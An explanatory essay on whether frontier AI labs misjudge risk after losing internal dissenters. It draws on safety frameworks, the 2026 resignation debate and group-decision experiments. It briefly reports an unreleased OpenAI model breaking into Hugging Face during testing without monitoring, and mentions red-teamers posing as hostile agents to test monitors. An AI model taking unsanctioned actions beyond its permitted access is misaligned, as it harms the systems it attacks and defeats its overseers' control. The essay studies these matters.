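# Does losing internal dissenters make a frontier AI lab judge risk worse?

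## What the question asks

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models. Each lab has to estimate how likely its models are to do serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Some of the employees who contribute to this risk judgment think their company rates the danger too low. Several of these dissenters have resigned since 2024, and labs have dismissed others. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

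Whether a lab judges risk worse without its internal dissenters is a question about groups as much as about AI. Psychologists have studied dissent since the 1950s, and management researchers have studied it in working teams, banks and space agencies. Almost none of their evidence comes from AI labs, so to apply it to one, a reader needs to know how a lab reaches its judgments and at what points a single objector could change them.

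### How a lab arrives at a risk judgment

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI company names the harms it worries about and the level of capability at which it will take extra precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the frameworks by the evaluation organisation METR, lists features including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and some form of internal and external oversight.

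The capability levels are known as thresholds. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which an existing danger grows significantly, and a Critical threshold, at which an unprecedented danger appears. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High threshold, and during development as well at the Critical threshold.

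Staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores will count as warning signs. If its reviewers want more evidence, they can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by experts. A low score doesn't prove the model lacks a skill, because the testers may have missed the best way to elicit it. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

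After the tests, OpenAI applies what it repeatedly calls "holistic judgment" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains its practices to regulators. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Dissent can matter only because these decisions require judgment. If a measurement alone could settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, an objector could do little more than check the measurement.

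Staff then write up the judgment. At OpenAI, they compile one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure. In-house experts draft the report, and the company asks for internal feedback, particularly on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval. They then send the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. At least 200 employees can read the final text unredacted.

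In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration. Safety cases are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

So a critic might be an expert who drafts, a colleague who comments, or one of the few who approve. A lab also judges each model's risk more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own precautions.

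### Judgment and decision

Judging how dangerous a model is differs from deciding whether to train or release it, and OpenAI gives the two tasks to different people. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, assesses the model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The panel cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word, because the leadership can decide without it, though OpenAI's board may reverse the decision. The leadership also appoints the panel's members and chair. Anthropic separates the two tasks less sharply, because the same two officers decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next.

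A lab can judge a model to be dangerous and still release it. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this finding in *Path to Astra*, together with stronger safeguards for release. People who accept OpenAI's risk estimate can still disagree about whether the release is sound.

Competition mostly affects the decision whether to release a model. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it declines to commit alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison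 with rivals, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its own protections stay stricter than the rival's. Under either policy, a lab could judge its model's risk correctly and still release it because of what a competitor had done.

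A bad estimate can also lead directly to a bad decision. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An internal critic might catch this sort of error, or might make it too. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework and has made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing, so overestimating a danger also wastes resources.

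"Worse" here has to mean less accurate, not less cautious. A lab that lost its most worried employees would probably grow bolder, but if it had been too fearful before, its estimates would improve. Accuracy is nearly impossible to check directly for catastrophes. If one lab puts the chance of a disaster this year at 1% and another, with the same model, puts it at 10%, both expect a year without one, so such a year does little to show which was right. The evidence therefore comes from experiments and other industries, where researchers can compare what a group believed with what turned out to be true.

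### Who counts as a dissenter

A dissenter is a group member who holds and voices a view that the majority rejects. Someone who keeps their doubts private is not a dissenter. Genuine dissent, also called authentic dissent in the research literature, is disagreement by someone who believes what they are arguing. A devil's advocate is someone the group assigns to argue against its preferred view, whatever they believe.

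A safety-minded critic is a dissenter who thinks the model, or the company's course, is more dangerous than most colleagues believe. An employee who thinks the lab exaggerates a danger is also a dissenter, and the lab might judge risk worse without that person too.

A critic differs from a whistleblower, though people often confuse the two. A whistleblower takes information outside the organisation, to a regulator, a journalist or the public, usually because he or she believes that somebody has done wrong. A critic may agree that everyone followed the framework and still think the estimate is too low by a factor of five. Labs' formal complaint channels do not fit her case very well. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, promises protection from retaliation and updates its board on the reports every quarter. OpenAI invites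 employees to raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company carries it out. But putting a risk at 1% when a colleague would say 5% is not a breach. The critic has to raise that kind of disagreement during drafting and feedback, where she depends on her colleagues' patience.

A red-teamer attacks the model to find out what it will do. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, before launching its model GPT-4o. OpenAI also describes a kind of test in which red-teamers pretend to be a hostile AI agent to see whether the monitoring systems catch them. A red-teamer can find an alarming flaw and still agree with everyone else at the lab about how much it matters. Red-teaming produces evidence, and the critic disputes how others interpret it,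 though one person can do both jobs.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this subject in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked what people do when a firm, party or state they belong to or buy from declines. He called it exit when they leave, as a customer does by switching brands, and voice when they stay and object.

Hirschman worried that easy exit would weaken voice. The people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first and, if they have somewhere else to go, to leave first, so the organisation loses those who would have complained loudest. A safety researcher with offers from other employers fits this description well. But Hirschman also thought that the possibility of exit makes voice more effective, since managers listen harder to someone who might leave.

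He also did not assume that staying means being heard. When American officials doubted the Vietnam War but kept their posts, he wrote, their colleagues turned them into house dissenters. Everybody knew in advance what they would say and could therefore discount it. When a critic in that position leaves, the group loses much less than one would expect from her title.

### The chain behind a "yes"

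For the loss of a critic to make a lab's decisions worse, four things have to happen in order:

1. A critic leaves.
2. Fewer objections or facts reach the group that makes the judgment.
3. The group's estimate of the risk becomes less accurate.
4. The decision becomes worse.

Suppose all four links hold at an invented lab that is about to release a model for writing software. The draft report puts the chance that the model will help somebody shut down a hospital network within a year at 2%. Ines, one of the drafters, correctly thinks that the testers gave the model too little time for each attempt and that the true figure is about 8%. The lab's rule is to add costly monitoring whenever the estimate is above 5%. Ines resigns a week before the review. Nobody else has noticed the time limit, so the group approves the 2% estimate and the lab releases the model without monitoring. If Ines had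 been at the review, the group would have rerun the test, raised its estimate to 7% and paid for the monitoring.

Changing one fact would be enough to make the estimate the same as if Ines had stayed. The lab might hire her back as an outside reviewer of the same report, which would keep her in the discussion. Her colleague Tomas might have read the same test logs and raised the same objection, or the group might have read a memo she left.

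Ines could also be wrong. Suppose the model does no better with more time, and 2% was a good estimate. If she had stayed, she might have talked the group into 7%, in which case her leaving made its judgment more accurate, the opposite of the third link. Or the group might have heard her out and kept its estimate at 2%.

A lab's risk estimate can get worse without changing what the lab does. Suppose a rival released an equally capable model on Monday, and the chief executive decided that afternoon to ship without monitoring, regardless of the report's risk estimate. The lab would then do the same thing with a bad estimate as with a good one. A threshold can have the same effect even without a rival. If the rule required monitoring only above 10%, estimates of 2% and 7% would both lead to release without monitoring.

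If each of the three steps after a departure held six times in ten, the departure would worsen a given decision about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). These figures are made up, and multiplying several probabilities makes almost any story look unlikely. A lab also makes many judgments in a year, so one absence can worsen more than one of them. And the probability of each step should take into account the steps before it. The conditions that drove Ines out may also have led Tomas to keep quiet, in which case six in ten is too low for the second step at the labs where people worry about it most.

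### Four ways to lose a critic

"Leaves" covers several kinds of event, which may have different effects. Someone who resigns can choose when to go, hand over her notes, and tell colleagues what to look out for. If Hirschman was right, though, the people who cared most are disproportionately likely to resign.

When an employer dismisses someone, it chooses who leaves and when, and there may be no handover. The people who remain also draw conclusions about what can happen to someone who objects, whether or not the objection was the real reason for the dismissal. If they go quiet as a result, which researchers call a chilling effect, the group may lose far more objections than the dismissed person ever raised.

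Reassigning a critic keeps her knowledge in the company, where colleagues can still consult her, but it removes her from the group that drafts the report. Outsiders seldom hear about reassignments.

Closing a team removes posts as well as people. After a resignation, a manager can hire a successor with the same duties, but after a closure, it may be nobody's job to ask the questions the team asked. Alternatively, the former members may keep asking them in the teams that build the models, where more people will hear them. The announcement of the reorganisation would probably read the same in both cases.

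## Three answers and the people who give them

Most of the public argument about departures in the autumn of 2026 concerned whether a worried employee ought to resign. People answered partly on moral grounds, but each answer also rests on a belief about how such an employee affects a lab while she works there. Some people think internal critics improve a lab's judgment, so losing them makes it worse. Others think these critics change little, slowly take on their employer's way of reasoning, and would do more good elsewhere. The labs have offered parts of a third answer, that a company can let particular critics go and rely on procedures or outsiders to test its judgment.

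### Critics inside improve the judgment

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with many readers in AI safety, published *Against SURA* in October 2026. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a position he rejects. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). Alexander says supporters of SURA want safety-minded companies and countries to stop developing advanced AI even if their rivals continue. He says they also want safety-minded employees to quit, whether those employees make models safer or more capable, and even if their company behaves better than its competitors.

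Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagrees with the essay but tries to state its reasoning in a form that Alexander would accept. In his version, the best outcome would be a worldwide pause, which Alexander calls Plan A, but it probably won't happen. So in many of the futures that turn out well, companies kept racing and somehow did it safely, which Alexander calls Plan C. Plan C goes better if the leading companies take the danger seriously. A campaign to get everyone to stop, whatever their rivals do, wrecks Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A, and Alexander doubts that it even improves those.

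People who agree with him often add that when a worried researcher resigns, the lab hires somebody else, who will probably be nearly as good at the job and less worried. They argue that if hundreds resign, the lab will keep building models at close to its old speed, with fewer people who would insist on disclosing an accident or ask for a delay.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause is unlikely and that much of the hope lies in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's best point. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone followed SURA to the letter. But each employee decides only for themselves, and a researcher who leaves and explains why takes one voice out of the company and may alarm many people outside it. Mowshowitz expects, though he isn't sure, that a reasonable number of such departures would help even if the race continues.

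That is a fair reply to an employee who asks what she should do, but departures don't all harm a lab's judgment equally. If only two members of a drafting group understand a certain test, the group loses little when one leaves. It loses much more when the other follows, because no one left understands the test.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander argued against a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving describes a company that halts its training runs on its own terms, moves the researchers to safety and product work, and resumes if no rival follows. Nobody has to leave under such a pause, so the company keeps its critics. If Irving is right, Alexander's argument about Plan C counts much more against mass resignation than against a company's temporary pause.

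This bears on risk judgment only if worried employees improve their colleagues' estimates. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth gives a reason to think they would. Her book *In Defense of Troublemakers* (2018) defends dissent in general, and she summarised it in an interview with Ilaria Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that once one person breaks the unanimity, the others feel free to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong. In her view the dissenter has to be sincere, because colleagues start to rethink an issue when they see that someone really believes something else, but not when someone playing the part gives them the same information.

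Nemeth's claim matters because critics are often wrong. Suppose that Ines, the drafter in the earlier example, is mistaken about the time limit in the tests. On Nemeth's view, her objection might still have sent Tomas back to the logs, where he would have found a different flaw that nobody had suspected. When she leaves, the lab therefore loses more than her correct objections, which are all she contributes on a simpler view of what critics are for.

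One of Nemeth's figures is weaker evidence than she suggests. She says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time, and reads this as a sign of the majority's enormous power. But twelve people who have heard the same trial may mostly agree because the evidence is clear, in which case the first majority is usually right and the verdict should match it. To find out whether unanimity misleads people, researchers need problems with a known answer.

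Nemeth and Alexander are also awkward allies. Alexander wants the leading labs to take the danger of AI seriously. Nemeth complains that American presidents appoint cabinets that mix sexes and races but pick every member for loyalty and a similar ideology. A lab that hired only people concerned about AI would have the same problem, with too little disagreement about the danger.

Anthropic may be such a company. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) writes that many of his colleagues were terrified by the risks of the systems they were building. His manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. At a lab like that, a worried researcher may hold the majority view of the danger. When she leaves, her colleagues lose her expertise but not a dissenter. The dissenters would be people who find the danger exaggerated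 or think the company should not exist. So Alexander's argument and Nemeth's fit together best at a lab where few researchers are worried.

### Critics inside change little

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the deep learning methods behind current AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He concedes that those who stay have far more information and resources than the public, and says he does not mean to judge them. But he thinks safety efforts at the companies do too little to slow the race, partly because they get in the way of shipping the next model, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He adds that organisations outside the labs are working on safer kinds of AI and need staff.

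His letter claims that insiders have little influence, that they deceive themselves, and that they could do more elsewhere. Any one of these could be true without the others.

#### How much influence insiders have

Bengio's evidence on influence comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic the month before. Coxon told *Time* that his colleagues felt something close to resignation about the race. He said they focused on trying to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance that the whole enterprise would spiral out of control.

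*New York Magazine* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in different years and for different reasons. The eight had known about the dangers before they joined but later lost trust in the people in charge, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers starting to defect from their own companies?") in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026). Staff described leaders who listened carefully, promised changes and then did not make them.

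But all eight had left, and an employee who gets the change she asked for has less reason to leave. People who stayed give a different impression. Maria Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt within OpenAI and Anthropic and reshaping both companies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that 394 of the company's employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

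Anthropic has since taken some costly steps. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) credits it with delaying its next large training run, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Employees who stayed may have brought this about, as may those who left. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon announced his resignation, and that the heads of the labs then called for a slowdown themselves. Pressure from the two groups came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell which influenced the companies.

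Benton describes a different obstacle. In his view, competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Researchers who want to do right feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they go on, and less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. He doesn't say that his former colleagues had talked themselves out of their fears. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that the world should treat extinction from AI as a priority. Bengio noticed the same thing at the United Nations Security Council, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his.

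If Benton is right, losing a critic changes the lab's estimate of risk little, because the people who remain already share it. On Benton's account, the lab goes wrong later, when it decides what to do. If so, improving the estimates is a less promising way to make AI safer, and a critic's departure does less damage than Alexander fears.

#### Whether insiders deceive themselves

The other explanation is that people inside a lab stop seeing the danger clearly. Critics of the labs think something like what economists call regulatory capture happens to safety staff. A captured regulator comes to see things as the industry does. The psychological process is motivated reasoning, in which people accept weak arguments for a conclusion they want and look hard for faults in arguments against it.

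Bengio offers himself as an example. For a long time he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, so he was, in his words, "believing what I needed to believe". He told himself that catastrophic risks, if they existed at all, were remote, and that others would find a fix in time. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out and he saw how much further the technology had advanced than he had assumed.

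This is evidence about risk judgment in the strict sense, since Bengio's estimate of the danger was too low by his own later standards. But he was a university professor at the time, and attachment to his work was enough to mislead him. He changed his mind because of a surprising piece of evidence, while still in the same job. His story is better evidence that people who build AI underrate its dangers than that resigning corrects the error.

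Zarkesh's letter, published on 26 November 2026, is more relevant to the question. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and quit about three months before writing the letter. He then had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. He had begun to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but he says he realized only after leaving how much motivated reasoning had shaped his views.

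Zarkesh explains how decent people could go wrong together. Anthropic's staff join because they believe the world is better off if careful people build powerful AI. If Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, it does good by staying ahead of them. Any safety measure that might lose it the lead then needs a very strong justification. And since the case for racing depends on the competitors being worse, everyone has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. An employee who comes to believe that OpenAI shares her concerns has to ask whether her work was necessary, a question Zarkesh found deeply unsettling. He adds that a bias is particularly hard to notice when clever, well-meaning people all share it.

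Zarkesh thinks this explains a drift in the company's strategy. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think that pushing towards self-improving AI was desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Zarkesh does not accuse anyone of bad faith. He expects reasonable arguments against almost any agreement to slow down, and thinks even Anthropic may struggle to tell which of them it accepts on the merits and which it accepts because they suit its position.

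The bias he describes is more about rivals than models, so it mainly affects decisions that depend on a comparison with competitors. It has less effect on a lab's estimate of what its own model can do. A critic of safety tests could do her job well even if she shared all her colleagues' prejudices about OpenAI.

There are also ordinary reasons to be cautious about testimony like his. Having given up a job at Anthropic, he has a motive to conclude that leaving was right, just as he once had a motive to conclude that staying was right. The people around him now will have biases too. And he led an infrastructure team, so his letter does not show how well people whose job is to assess risk resist the same pressure.

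Some support for Zarkesh doesn't depend on his self-knowledge. Bengio observes that each American company claims it must develop the technology first because no one else will use it morally, and these claims can't all be true. Similarly, if employees at three labs each stay because they believe theirs is the most careful, at least two of the groups are mistaken.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, makes the same point against Alexander. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C as one in which the careful companies build up a lead, pause together just before AI becomes too dangerous, make one system safe and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He thinks this is much the same as a cruder plan to dominate everyone else, since both assume that "we are the good guys", which people on the other side of a conflict generally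 believe about themselves too. Alexander answers, in a passage Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that he would prefer a pause that everyone joins, and after that a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

In the online discussion *safety researchers should take public stance*, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable sees speeding up progress as a downside of the job, but thinks it is worth accepting so that Anthropic has more influence. The employee would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way, but doubts that they do. The 394 signatures at OpenAI are some evidence that they might. The employee also reports voicing such views inside the company quite regularly, so Anthropic does not seem to have fully captured this person.

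#### What they can do outside

Bengio can offer people another place to work: LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded that tries to build AI that will not scheme against its users. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is recruiting for it, so he has an interest in the answer.

Benton chose a different kind of outside work, leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR, the evaluation organisation. He thinks the technical means of holding back AI progress can be built, but that political will is missing, and so is legal protection, because companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might break antitrust law. Voters and politicians won't supply the will while they can't see what is happening, and he warns that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to report accidents and near misses, disclose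 how fast their models are improving, and submit to independent assessment, little of which a safety researcher can do from inside a lab.

Coxon's resignation is probably the best recent example in favor of leaving. The public learned a lot from it, and the company's risk assessors lost little, because he had worked at Anthropic for about four months, on making models more capable and autonomous. A lab would lose more if someone left after spending years learning where its tests go wrong. Her departure might also make less news, and she could not take the models and test logs with her. Most of what she knew about a particular system would be out of date within months.

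Bengio's advice and Alexander's may both be sound for different people. Neither does much to settle whether the lab judges risk worse after someone resigns, because a resignation can be good for the world and still leave the lab's next report less accurate.

### A lab can do without particular critics

The third answer is that a lab may part with someone who has broken its trust, or with whom nobody can work, and judge risk as well as before. The argument is that staff at a frontier lab handle information that could do harm in the wrong hands, so the lab has to be able to trust them; that constant conflict wears a team down; and that other people, or a good procedure, can raise the objections a particular critic would have raised. No one seems to defend all of this in public. The parts come from different people who were arguing about different things.

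OpenAI has argued for the first piece. When it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it cited a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and denied that the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). Even if OpenAI is right about why they had to go, it could still assess its models less well without them.

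#### Trust and confidentiality

The case for confidentiality is stronger than its critics sometimes admit, and part of it comes from Zarkesh, who is no defender of the labs. He writes that the lineage of labs' base models and the speed at which those models are improving are among their most closely guarded secrets. He also thinks Anthropic has sped up Chinese AI through distillation, in which developers there trained their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's. If a model's ordinary outputs help a rival that much, details of how Anthropic trained it could help more. A lab that thinks its rivals are careless will see such a leak as a danger to everyone as well as a commercial loss.

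Secrecy can also protect criticism. People who draft a risk report will be franker about weak safeguards if they expect the draft to stay within the company. Once drafts start to leak, managers will probably let fewer people read them, and drafters will word them to limit legal risk. Internal critics would then have less information, so a single leak could reduce disagreement within the lab more than firing the leaker would.

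In their letter of reply, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, also appeal to trust but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who work on safety see risks first and need outside experts to help them work out what to do. In their view, the freedom to seek that help without fear, under well-defined procedures, is "itself an essential safety mechanism". If conduct that was normal last month is now a ground for sudden dismissal, everybody has to guess what is allowed.

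Korbak and colleagues complain that OpenAI's confidentiality rules are unclear, but they don't ask it to give up confidentiality. Whoever is right about what they did, they have the better argument on this point, because OpenAI's need for secrecy justifies strict rules but not vague ones. An employee who knows exactly what she may not disclose can argue freely about everything else. If she doesn't know, her safest course is to say less about all of it, and the lab loses objections that would have revealed nothing confidential.

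How much secrecy the work requires is also open to question. Zarkesh describes how OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well each model predicts text, with no assurance that competitors would do the same. Labs had treated these numbers as among their most valuable secrets, and an OpenAI employee who revealed them earlier might have lost her job. Zarkesh reads the disclosure as an olive branch that makes an agreement to slow down more plausible, though he allows that a pacing scheme based on this measure might suit OpenAI.

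#### The cost of conflict

In *Task Versus Relationship Conflict*, the management researchers Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart (2003) pooled studies of working teams and found that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse, even when the conflict was about the work itself. This may be because a drafting group that reopens the same argument every week has less time to run tests, and its members can start to hear each objection as an attack.

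A lab could not safely justify a dismissal with this finding. Teams also argue more when things are already going badly, so the poor performance may come before the arguing. And performance in such studies can mean speed, output or a manager's rating rather than the accuracy of an estimate. A group that quickly agrees on an estimate of 2% has performed well by some of these measures even if the right answer is 8%.

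Still, a weaker version of this view is hard to deny. Some people object to everything, and their colleagues stop listening, as happened to the doubters over Vietnam whom Hirschman described. A lab would probably benefit from replacing such a person with someone who objected less often and chose their objections better. But managers who are tired of hearing a sound objection will also describe the person making it as someone who objects to everything.

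#### Other sources of challenge

The closest thing to a defense of the last piece is in the labs' own policies. Anthropic's round of staff feedback on draft reports and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group don't depend on any one person, so in principle both keep working after a critic leaves.

Even Nemeth, who thinks little of devil's advocates, accepts a procedure that is demanding enough. She describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that decides to make a purchase and then requires a memo arguing against it. The memo's writer spends several days setting out why the decision is wrong, then has to defend the argument under questioning. Nemeth calls this "a clone of authentic dissent", and about as close to it as an organisation can get without an actual dissenter. A lab could require the same kind of memo before each release, but the writer would need several days and full access to the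 test results, which most labs would be reluctant to give while racing their competitors.

Outside reviewers are the other substitute. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now host embedded assessors, who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's but answer to another organisation. Benton's move to METR suggests that a critic who leaves can take some of her knowledge to a body that examines her old employer. People who want critics to leave and people who think labs can manage without them therefore rely on the same few organisations.

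Outside review and internal procedures may not fully make up for the loss of particular critics, because both depended partly on the three dismissed researchers. Korbak was METR's technical contact when it investigated how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Balesni also took part in that investigation, and worked on tests of whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Wang was one of the two leaders of OpenAI's work on safety cases.

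OpenAI can appoint successors, and a new contact will eventually learn which logs an outside investigator should see. But an outside assessor has to ask somebody at the lab where the problems are. If the remaining employees have concluded that talking to assessors is risky, they will answer correctly but briefly, and the assessor may never learn what she should have asked. The third answer holds only if a lab can lose a critic without frightening the others.

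### Where the answers part

The disagreement depends on four questions of fact. Few of the people quoted above have answered all four, so some entries in the table give the answer a view needs to be consistent.

| Question | Critics improve the judgment | Critics change little | A lab can do without particular critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does disagreement make estimates more accurate? | Yes, even when the critic is wrong | It might, but insiders come to share the lab's assumptions | Up to a point, after which the conflict costs too much |
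| Can a lab assign someone to disagree? | Hardly, because colleagues respond to real belief | Only to people who don't depend on the lab | Yes, through a demanding procedure or an outside reviewer |
| What happens to those who remain? | They agree too easily | Many were already resigned to the race | They go on objecting, provided the rules are clear |
| Do estimates sway decisions? | Often enough to matter | Seldom, because competition decides | Yes, because the lab's policy ties its actions to them |

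A person can combine parts of different answers. Benton's account is consistent with a lab that estimates risk accurately but doesn't change what it does as a result. Someone could also agree with Nemeth that sincere dissent improves a group's thinking, and with Zarkesh that a few years at a lab will make most people less sincere, and so want critics inside labs for limited terms.

Each answer also makes predictions that researchers could test. If Nemeth is right, groups that contain a mistaken dissenter should do better than unanimous groups on problems with a known answer, but groups in which an actor plays the dissenter should not. If Bengio and Zarkesh are right about self-deception, safety staff should give lower estimates of the danger the longer they have worked at a lab, and should raise their estimates after they leave, even if they have learned nothing new about the models. If a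 lab can do without particular critics, its remaining staff should file as many objections in the year after a critic is dismissed as in the year before.

The last question is the hardest to study from outside because labs publish their decisions more readily than earlier drafts. But if competition determines release decisions, there should be cases where a risk estimate rose during the review, say from 2% to 7%, and the lab kept the same release date and safeguards.

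## Whether disagreement makes groups more accurate: the experiments

Nemeth claims that a group can gain even from a mistaken dissenter. To test this, researchers need a problem whose answer they know and that most groups get wrong. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, created such problems by giving each group member only part of the evidence, chosen so that members would start out preferring the wrong option. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each alone holds.

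Groups are bad at these problems. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) report that 83% of groups chose the best option when all members had all the facts, but only 18% did when members held different facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod later pooled 65 studies of this kind and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when finding it required unshared facts, as Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. So groups often fail to use information their members already have. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether a dissenter would help groups use it.

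### Choosing a pilot

The researchers asked students to act as an airline's selection committee and choose a pilot for long-distance flights. Each of the four candidates, A to D, had ten attributes. Some were good, such as being able to concentrate for long periods, and some were bad, such as a reputation as a know-it-all. The researchers picked attributes that other students had rated as clearly good or bad and about equally important, so the best candidate was the one with the most good attributes. This was C, who had seven good attributes and three bad, while the others each had four good and six bad.

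No member of the committee sees these totals. Everybody learns all four good facts about A, but each member learns a different two of the six bad ones. The same goes for B and D. The researchers did the reverse with C. Everybody learns the three bad facts and one of the good ones, and each member also learns two of the other six good ones.

| | A, B and D (each) | C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three members know | 4 good | 1 good, 3 bad |
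| Facts that only one member knows | 6 bad | 6 good |
| What any one member sees | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| What the group knows in total | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

So C looks like the weakest of the four to each member. In pretests, 62 of 71 students who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 9 of 83 who saw only one member's share.

The students had 25 minutes to study and memorise their sheets. They handed the sheets in and wrote down which candidate they preferred. Experimenters used these answers to form groups of three. They told each group that its members had partly different information, that one candidate was clearly the best, and that the group had to decide unanimously. The results cover 135 groups in six conditions.

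| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, the third another | 28% |
| All three prefer different wrong candidates | 25% |
| Two prefer the same wrong candidate, the third prefers C | 65% |
| Two prefer different wrong candidates, the third prefers C | 59% |
| No hidden profile: every member knows all the facts | 100% |

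Groups with one dissenter against two did about as well as groups split three ways. The researchers had planned from the start to combine the two kinds of group for their main comparisons. Among groups that disagreed, 26% found the right answer when nobody favoured C, and 62% found it when one member did.

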